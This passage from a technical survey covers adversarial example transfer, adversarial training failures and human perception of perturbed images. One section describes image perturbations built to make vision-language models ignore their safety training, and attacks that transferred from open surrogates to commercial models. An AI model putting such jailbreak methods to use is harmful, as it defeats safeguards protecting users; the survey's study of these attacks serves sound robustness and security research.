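Shaar and colleagues infer that the two kinds of network are more alike in their sensitivity to smooth changes than to fine ones. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because their method penalises changes above 16/255 but doesn't forbid them. Some pixels may therefore have changed by more than the usual limit.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

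Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that robust networks make good surrogates, even though they are hard to attack. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and tested attacks made on small surrogates against larger targets, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs, again at 16/255. The table gives the targets' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

| Surrogates | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
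|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates have an advantage of only about 6 points against standard targets, but 35 points against robust ones. However, the robust targets have less accuracy to lose, because they classify only 50% to 69% of unmodified images correctly.

Awad and colleagues explain the result by which parts of an image the networks respond to. In their example pictures, a standard network responds to the texture of an ostrich's feathers and to patches of background, while a robust one responds to the bird's head, body and legs. An attack on the robust network has to disturb these parts, which other networks also use.

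The weakness that robust networks share seems to appear mainly when perturbations are much larger than those the networks were trained to resist. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of 2 levels and attacked them with changes of 16. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD attacks at 4/255 transferred between four robust networks only 5.8% of the time on average. Even with full access to these networks, PGD fooled them on only 14% to 42% of images.

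Transfer is also poor between a standard and a robust version of the same architecture. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD examples made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust version fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time. At 16/255, however, PGD examples made on a robust Swin transformer fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time. Robust networks may not rely on the fragile patterns that attacks on standard networks change. Attacks on robust networks may change patterns that every network uses, but need a large perturbation to change them enough.

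### Which similarities matter

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in several ways at once. To vary these differences systematically, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 networks to tell real from manipulated faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. This gave 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target, counting each direction separately.

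They attacked every network at 8/255 with two methods. One was a version of AutoAttack, and the other averaged its gradients over slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image and was designed to cross the decision boundary by a margin. Both fooled the surrogates almost every time. On other networks, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and the averaging attack 19.5%. The next table shows the increase in transfer, in percentage points, when surrogate and target shared one property and the other relevant properties were held fixed.

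| Shared property | AutoAttack | Averaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack, so no single measure of similarity between two networks could rank the pairs correctly for both attacks. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same design have similar local decision boundaries, while networks with the same data learn overlapping patterns, and that each attack exploits one kind of similarity more than the other. They didn't measure gradients or internal representations, so this explanation is a conjecture. They also trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how much two otherwise identical networks would differ by chance.

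Low average transfer gives a target little protection against an attacker who can try many surrogates. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any perturbation worked, excluding surrogates with the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images. They found one for 64.5% of images on average. This figure is less alarming given the number of attempts. At least 30 surrogates and two attacks give 60 or more attempts per image, so a 1.7% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 64.5% if the attempts were independent. The attacker would also need feedback from the target to know which attempt had worked.

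### Aligned gradients and shared subspaces

How similar do two networks have to be for an attack to transfer? Suppose that both are roughly linear near an image, and that the shortest successful attack on the target has length $r$. The surrogate's gradient makes an angle $\theta$ with the target's. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient then moves the image only $\epsilon\cos\theta$ towards the target's boundary, so it succeeds if

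$$\cos\theta\ \ge\ \frac r\epsilon .$$

With a budget of $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a shortest attack of $r = 0.1$, an attack transfers if the two networks' gradients have a cosine of at least 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the gradients must be much better aligned than chance but can still be far from identical. If $r$ is larger than $\epsilon$, as it often is for a robust target, no surrogate can produce a successful attack within the budget.

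Demontis and colleagues proposed a similar account in 2018. According to the summary in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025), transfer depends on the size of the target's gradients, their alignment with the surrogate's, and the variability of the loss the attacker optimises. The last factor fits the benchmark results, in which methods that steady or average the gradient transfer better.

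The angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model the attack is built on. So if attacks transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse, alignment can't explain the difference, at least in this linear picture. The convolutional targets might have smaller values of $r$, or the attacks built on transformers might overfit less.

According to Cox and Bunzel, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) found that transferable adversarial examples can fill a continuous subspace of about 25 dimensions. The linear picture shows how so many directions can work. If the shortest attack has length $r$, an attack of length $\epsilon$ succeeds when its direction has a cosine of at least $r/\epsilon$ with the gradient. For perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most $(\epsilon/r)^2$ of them can work. A budget five times the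 length of the shortest attack allows 25.

The number of dimensions in adversarial subspaces can't explain why attacks transfer unless the networks' boundaries are already similar. The usual argument is that larger subspaces are more likely to overlap, but two unrelated 25-dimensional subspaces in a space of 3,072 dimensions almost surely meet only at zero, and a direction in one typically keeps just 9% of its length when projected onto the other. The number of dimensions does help explain why transfer is hard to prevent, since blocking one shared direction would leave many others.

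### Shared patterns and different mistakes

If networks learn the same non-robust features, their boundaries should be similar and attacks should transfer between them. Transfer should then be greater between networks trained on the same data, which Mamede and colleagues confirmed, strongly for one attack and weakly for the other. This would also explain transfer between networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of image, because the features are common to images of that kind.

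The simplest version of the account also predicts that both networks will make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues found in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) that the same adversarial example can fool two models into different wrong answers. They explain this by arguing that models can respond to the same non-robust feature in different ways. The models would still share features, but the theory could no longer predict whether they will make the same mistake unless it also specified how each model uses a feature.

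Attacks that aim for a chosen class test the same point. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-50, it never produced the chosen class in the other networks, even with a perturbation size of 16/255. This is partly a failure of the attack, because in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, an attack that learns the best combination of image transformations produced the chosen class 80.5% of the time in VGG-16 and 41.5% in ViT. ResNet-50 evidently shares many class-specific patterns with these networks, but ordinary gradient steps mostly find changes that work only on ResNet-50.

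### Attacks on internal representations

A third account attributes transfer to how networks arrange features internally, and the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues support it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on the internal representation transfer only when the two networks' internal geometries match, while attacks on the input can transfer even between networks with very different internals.

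Their proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and combines them with weights $w$ into an output:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Suppose one model has representation $\phi(x)$ and weights $w$, and a second model stores the same information in different coordinates, with representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$ for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two changes cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of the input transfers perfectly between them.

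Now suppose the attacker instead adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the internal list of numbers. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but the second's changes by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For example, take $H=2$ and $w=(1,0)$, and let the attacker raise the first number by 1. The first network's output rises by 1. The second network's output doesn't change if $Q$ is a rotation by 90 degrees, and falls by 1 if $Q$ is a rotation by 180 degrees.

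For a random rotation, we can calculate what usually happens. The best attack of a given $L_2$ length points along $w$, and the ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. The average of $R$ is zero, so half of the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its typical size is

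$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} .$$

With $H=512$, this is 0.035. An attack that moves the first network's output by 10 moves the second's by about 0.35 on average, in either direction. The chance of keeping even a fifth of the effect is below 1 in 10,000. (Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with $H$, but that is true only of the chance of exceeding a fixed fraction. The average falls like $1/\sqrt H$, so it halves when $H$ quadruples.)

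They then tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds to about 95% accuracy. They looked for one perturbation that would make the networks classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class, and added it either to the pixels or to the output of a hidden layer. The pixel perturbations worked almost as well on new networks as on those they were made for. The hidden-layer perturbations worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on new ones, even when they were made using seven networks at once. Among the hidden-layer perturbations, those added at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there.

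The perturbations in this experiment were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget, 0.25, equals about 64 brightness levels. The results support the distinction between the two kinds of attack, but they don't show how well imperceptible changes transfer.

Gupta and colleagues attacked language models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that the models convert text into. These attacks mostly failed on independently developed models, although earlier work found that attacks written as text can transfer. The representation attacks did transfer among 13 versions of one model with different further training. Any two versions' representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The attacks varied a lot in strength from run to run, which limits the conclusions.

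### Image attacks on models that answer in text

In 2024, two groups perturbed images to try to make models that accept both images and text ignore their safety training. This worked on the attacked models but hardly ever on others, even when the attack had used eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why the attacks so rarely carried over.

Many such models have three parts: an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector that translates these into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. Gupta and colleagues compared several models and found that, in every pair, the projectors produced dissimilar outputs for the same pictures. They argue that an image therefore acts on the language model like a change to its internal representation, while text is the input that all models share.

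Two further experiments support this. In the first, text attacks made on two models at a time transferred to some of the 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger to models built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. In the second, Gupta and colleagues bypassed the encoder and projector by changing the projector's output directly, and these attacks also transferred.

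The proof doesn't quite cover this case, because it concerns an attacker who copies an internal perturbation unchanged into a second network. In an image attack, the attacker copies pixels, and the second model computes its own representation of them. If the two models computed the same function of the image, the attack would transfer perfectly, no matter how different their projectors were. The failure to transfer therefore shows that the models respond differently to attacked images. The dissimilar projectors are a plausible but unproven reason.

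Some image attacks do transfer. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, computed perturbations on open surrogate models, and the resulting images fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, also reported that attacks transferred from open models to commercial ones, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that newer models have since replaced. These attacks changed how the model interpreted the picture, whereas the ones that failed to transfer were meant to override its safety training. Image encoders may be more alike in how they represent a picture's content than language models are in how they respond to an unusual picture, but none of these papers tests this directly.

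### Predicting the transfer rate

Researchers have started to use the internal similarity of two models to estimate how well attacks transfer between them. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Cox and Bunzel propose using CKA to choose both similar and dissimilar surrogates, testing a model with them, and estimating the risk by regression, but they report no new measurements.

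*AnchorRep* (2026) compares the similarity of related language models, measured by CKA, with how well text attacks transfer between them. The correlation was 0.78 over 32 pairs and 0.91 over the 26 pairs that didn't include Hermes-2. Hermes-2 shows that high similarity doesn't guarantee transfer. It has high CKA with its relatives, but attacks made on Mistral, for example, succeeded on it only 12% of the time, compared with 56% to 72% on four other relatives of Mistral.

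CKA has two further limitations as a predictor. It gives the same score in both directions, so it can't predict when attacks will transfer better one way than the other. In its usual form, it also ignores rotations. Two networks whose internal representations differ only by a rotation would get a perfect score of 1, although Gupta and colleagues calculated that attacks on those representations almost never transfer. Some of the independent language models they compared had a CKA as high as 0.99. Cosine similarity between representations detects rotations, but it works only when the representations have the same number of dimensions. CKA may be the better guide for attacks on the input, where a rotation makes no difference.

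None of these accounts yet predicts the transfer rate for a particular pair of models. The linear formula comes closest, since it needs only the angle between two gradients and the target's distance to the boundary, but gradients change during a many-step attack. Mamede and colleagues have released their 240,000 attacked images and the results for every pair. Someone who rebuilt the detectors could measure their gradients, calculate a rate for each pair in each direction, and compare it with the published rate.

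Even an accurate formula wouldn't explain why the gradients align, because it would take their alignment as given. Gupta and colleagues likewise assume that the two networks compute the same function. Training explains why networks agree on natural images, since two networks with 95% accuracy must both be right on at least 90% of them. It doesn't directly explain why they agree on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The networks of Frei and colleagues agree on such inputs because gradient flow makes all of them sensitive to the same cluster centres. We don't know whether something similar happens in deep networks trained on photographs.

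## Unexplained effects of training against attacks

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image. Networks trained this way can become less accurate on unmodified images, become easier to attack with longer training, and lose their robustness within a few dozen batches. Nothing in the training objective suggests these effects. Robust accuracy also rises very slowly as researchers add data and computation.

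### Lower accuracy on unmodified images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, by about 8 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which every classifier must give up either accuracy or robustness. The class $y$ is +1 or −1. The first input value equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further values is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

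If $d=3{,}072$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, then $\eta$ is about 0.054. Each weak value predicts the class barely better than a coin toss, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by $2\eta$, about 0.11, can move the mean of the weak values from +0.054 to −0.054, so that they point to the wrong class. The same attack hardly changes the first value, which is either +1 or −1.

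Now suppose a classifier is right on 99% of unmodified inputs. The first value has the wrong sign in 5% of inputs. Even if all the classifier's mistakes fall among these, it gets four-fifths of them right, so it usually follows the weak values when they disagree with the first one. The attacker creates the same disagreement by reversing the weak values of an ordinary input, and the classifier then gives the wrong answer at least four times in five. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the first value scores 95% with or without the attack. More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the 19% limit applies to every classifier that is right on 99% of unmodified inputs.

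### Whether photographs force the same choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubt that real images resemble this task. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some colour value. If all possible images of different classes are more than 16 levels apart, twice the usual budget, then a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, by the same nearest-region argument that Pal and colleagues use. Classes were also far enough apart in datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers and in a subset of ImageNet, after Yang and colleagues removed a few duplicates and very noisy images. The classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated in this way, because their bell curves overlap.

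The proof assumes that every possible image of each class is available to the classifier, whereas a network is trained only on the training set. Yang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to this gap. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they found that an adversarially trained network resists attacks on most training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, helped in some cases. When combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robustness.

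*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how correctly labelled perturbations can make a model less accurate when data are limited. Suppose that a linear model has two weights, whose true values are 1 and 0, and that the original data don't constrain either. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. If we then add a perturbation that raises both inputs by 1 and, correctly, raises the output by 1, the learner sets both weights to 0.5. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further from its own. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

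Unlabelled data can correct this, because they reveal which inputs vary most. In robust self-training, a network with standard training first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original data. For linear regression without label noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method makes the model robust at no cost in clean accuracy. With 500,000 extra images, it recovered part of the loss on CIFAR-10:

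| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The accuracy lost by training for robustness fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. True labels would have added little, since *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images give over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones would.

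The two groups also report different effects of training-set size. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data are very scarce, most clearly for digits, but lowers it as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks with more data. Both findings can be true. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, in a simple model with a weak attacker, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training first widens and then closes as data are added.

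Results from the best defended networks also suggest that much of the loss comes from limited data. For an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the leading network on RobustBench is slightly more accurate on unmodified images than the undefended one. We still don't know whether the loss would disappear completely for the usual $L_\infty$ budget.

### Robust overfitting

With standard training, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at pass 100 through the data, and then fell to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they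 tried:

| Images and budget | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| SVHN, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best figures are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues picked the peak using the test images. Still, stopping early made ordinary adversarial training about as robust as TRADES and matched nearly all the improvements claimed for newer methods. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly only smoothed the decline and gave a lower peak. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the decline, and neither penalising large weights nor altering the training images did much better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data gave a better peak, and it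 did not always do so.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed test images that were robust when the network's robustness peaked but vulnerable by the end of training. It found that the network still classified these images correctly when they were not attacked. According to the paper, the network keeps the robust features but also memorises noise in the training images, and an attacker can use its sensitivity to that noise to override those features.

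Other accounts attribute robust overfitting to labels that don't fit their images, the loss on particular training images, or the way a network uses features of whole classes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes the last explanation and also shows that robust overfitting is much milder at a budget of 2/255 than at 8/255. This finding does little to show which account is right, because a larger budget makes an attacked training image more likely to no longer fit its label and also gives the network more perturbations to memorise.

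A more mathematical account starts from how abruptly the worst perturbation can change. In a linear model, an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget $c$ can lower the score by $c|w|$ by changing an input with weight $w$. The slope of this term jumps from $-c$ to $c$ as $w$ crosses zero, however small the change in $w$. According to *PRBench* (2025), Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps add a term to the upper bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, and concluded that this term contributes to robust overfitting. An upper bound doesn't determine when the decline will start or how far it will go.

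*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a low error on attacked test data, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are small enough. This guarantee fails for larger perturbations. To explain the curves of Rice and colleagues, researchers would have to measure signal and noise in real photographs and show that they fall outside the range the guarantee covers.

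### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes roughly ten times as much computation as standard training, so researchers have tried to train with a single gradient-sign step. This can work well for many passes through the data and then fail suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records one such failure on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass. The training loss did not reveal the failure because the network still resisted the one-step attack.

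A one-step attack works only if the loss keeps rising along the whole step. If the loss rises for the first half and then falls back to where it started, the attack ends at a point where the loss is low, so the image looks safe during training. An attack with smaller steps can still stop at the peak. Training can therefore lower the loss by bending the loss surface in this way instead of making the network robust.

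Pan repeated the training and saved the weights at short intervals, which showed that the collapse took only about 75 batches. In the 200 to 300 batches before it, the average cosine between the one-step attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Between two checkpoints on either side of the collapse:

- accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
- clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%;
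- the cosine between the two attacks fell from 0.82 to zero.

Since the training attack no longer had any effect, the network was essentially training on clean images. Testing with a weak three-step attack would not have revealed the failure either, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86%. Images with the smallest lead for the correct class tended to lose their robustness first, and the order was similar in a second, independent run.

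Several remedies are meant to keep the loss surface straight. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, prevented the collapse by penalising differences between the gradient at an image and at nearby random points. They also found that an earlier remedy, starting the attack from a random point, does not reliably prevent it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) got a similar benefit from adding noise to the image, and attributed this to a straighter loss surface rather than to the greater variety of training images. *SORA* (2026) lists further methods that adjust the step size or penalise abnormal adversarial examples, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) prevented the collapse at 8/255 by changing the norm of the training attack. The success of these methods supports the explanation,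 but none predicts the batch in which a given run will fail. In Pan's experiments, adding measurements during training changed which runs collapsed, because it altered the sequence of random numbers.

Pan argues that training does not undo the damage because gradient descent has almost no slope to follow back to robust weights. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% to 77% of the robustness. Pan therefore reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best. Half of the runs of an improved one-step method collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them, although four runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high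 as 53%.

The flat path explains why the network stays in its collapsed state better than it explains how the network got there. Pan's argument for averaging assumes that the weights wander without a consistent direction, but Pan says this assumption fails for plain one-step training, in which the collapse was recorded. In that kind of training, the averaged weights eventually drift too, and resetting to them does not save the network from collapse. Something must therefore push the weights in the wrong direction, and Pan's informal propositions don't explain what.

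### Slow returns to scale

If limited data cause much of the trouble, larger training sets and networks should help. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured by how much. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted the loss with

$$L=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E,$$

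where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. (This is the version for perfect artificial images. Worse images raise both $B$ and $E$.) With good images, the best use of extra computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise found that adding data without enlarging the network eventually stops helping.

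Using these results, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about 3 points above the previous record. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips at the time. Their largest runs used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates to almost a billion times more computation than they tested.

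Leaderboard results have hardly improved since 2024. MeanSparse is less than 2 points ahead, even on the more favourable of its two published scores. A leaderboard can miss results that nobody submits, but such a small gain is consistent with slow returns.

Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed these images to three members of their team and to GPT-4, and judged 727 invalid because the attacked image no longer clearly showed its original class. On 39% of the invalid images, at least two of the three people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

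The three people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 images on average. If they got every other attacked image right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement could be a coincidence, because the invalid images depend on which network the attack targets, and nobody searched for perturbations that fool these three people. The study still shows that a budget of 8 levels doesn't always preserve the true class. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images too. If so, adversarial training trains the network on some wrong labels, which might contribute to the loss of clean accuracy and to robust overfitting.

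### Why protection depends on the norm

A network trained against one kind of perturbation may remain vulnerable to another, because the budgets permit different changes. An $L_2$ perturbation of length 0.5, the usual budget, moves each value by about 13 levels if it is spread evenly over 100 colour values, which is more than an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 levels allows. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an $L_2$ length of 1.74, which exceeds the $L_2$ budget. A network that withstands every change of up to 8 levels per value is guaranteed to withstand $L_2$ perturbations only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget.

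Training against one norm can even reduce protection against another. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst perturbation of size $c$ lowers the score by $c\sum_i|w_i|$ in the $L_\infty$ norm and by $c\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ in the $L_2$ norm. The first penalty favours a few large weights, while the second favours many small ones. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies gradient descent in the $L_\infty$ case. It proves that if a linear classifier can separate the data with every input enlarged to include all its permitted perturbations, the weights approach the direction with the largest $L_2$ margin on the enlarged data. An earlier proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the input dimension, but this one allows any constant step size.

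Feng and Paudice give an example with two training inputs, $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, both of class +1, and a budget of 0.25. The classifier has no bias, so its boundary passes through zero. We can calculate the smallest perturbation that changes its answer on either input:

| Training | Ratio of the two weights | Smallest $L_\infty$ attack | Smallest $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 : 1 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
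| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 1 : 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training drops the second value because an attacker can reduce it to zero in the first input. This makes the classifier more robust in the $L_\infty$ norm and less robust in the $L_2$ norm. Deep networks can respond differently near different images, so we can't infer from this example how much protection they lose.

Convergence is also very slow. In this example, the distance from the final direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which leaves the weights about 11 degrees away after a million steps and 7 degrees after a trillion. Feng and Paudice also proved that no step size guarantees fast progress on all data. For any number of steps $T$ above a minimum, they construct a single input on which the loss is still above a fixed level after $T$ steps. The input has one large value and $16T^4$ tiny ones, and the weights on the tiny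 values keep overshooting zero. Even the smallest case the theorem covers has about 19 million input values, so the theorem does not show that training on CIFAR-10 must be slow.

Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss as the weights change, in deep networks. In standard training, sharpness usually rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ here is the step size, and stays there. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it rose and then gradually fell in all four kinds of network they tried. Random perturbations did not cause this fall, so it seems to depend on the attack. They proved a similar effect only for a model with two variables, not for deep networks. Some remedies for robust overfitting also favour flatter regions of the loss, so if adversarial training already moves towards such regions by itself, it is puzzling that it overfits. However, the experiments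 used a squared-error loss and the whole training set at every step, so sharpness may behave differently in the training runs where Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting.

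## How human and machine perception compare under attack

An adversarial example has to keep its true class, which for photographs is whatever people see. If small perturbations fooled people too, this standard would be unreliable. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoid this problem by defining an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, rather than one on which people and machines disagree. They take the true class to be the label that people give the original photograph, so someone who sees the altered version only briefly can be wrong about it, just as a network can.

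### Perturbations from standard networks

Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations on ten convolutional networks at once. They added a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, so the attack could not depend on details people would miss. The perturbations changed pixels by 32 brightness levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupt further processing, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. The flipped perturbation almost never changed the answers of two test networks.

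People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the controls. In an experiment of the same design, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Besides degrading the picture, the perturbations biased people towards the attack's target. When neither option was correct, such as when people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, they chose the target more than half of the time.

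Elsayed and colleagues concluded that adversarial images generally don't fool people who have unlimited time. But in an untimed cat-and-dog test by Veerabadran and colleagues, people made slightly more errors on adversarial images (13.5%) than on controls (8.9%), possibly because the perturbations hid useful parts of the animals.

Veerabadran and colleagues then used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels and let participants look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to pick the more cat-like or the more truck-like one. At 2 levels, their choices matched the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices of a network that was not used to compute the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time. If we assume that the perturbation decided some answers and the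 rest were random guesses, it decided about 4% of the people's answers and 71% of the network's.

With 389 participants, the 52% is statistically reliable, but it is a small shift in a choice that the photograph does not settle. When asked what an image showed, people made few errors even at 16 levels, whereas a network under attack confidently gives the wrong class.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) claims that people can guess the label a network gives an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of their success to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and reports near-chance agreement between people and the network after controlling for such factors.

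The small shifts still suggest that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns. Participants found perturbations from a transformer more convincing than those from a convolutional network, and the transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real information about the target class. But the overlap is limited. Across images, the effect on people and the effect on a separate network correlated at only 0.13 to 0.29.

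### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks influence people much more than those computed on standard networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people animal photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories. The perturbations had an $L_2$ length of up to 30, or about 20 levels per colour value on average. Perturbations computed on a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect, while those computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the latter were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

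Size alone can't explain this, because Elsayed and colleagues used larger perturbations, with lengths of up to 49 for an image of this size, and they had far less effect. The effect on people was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Disrupting people as much as a second robust network of the same kind took perturbations about twice as large.

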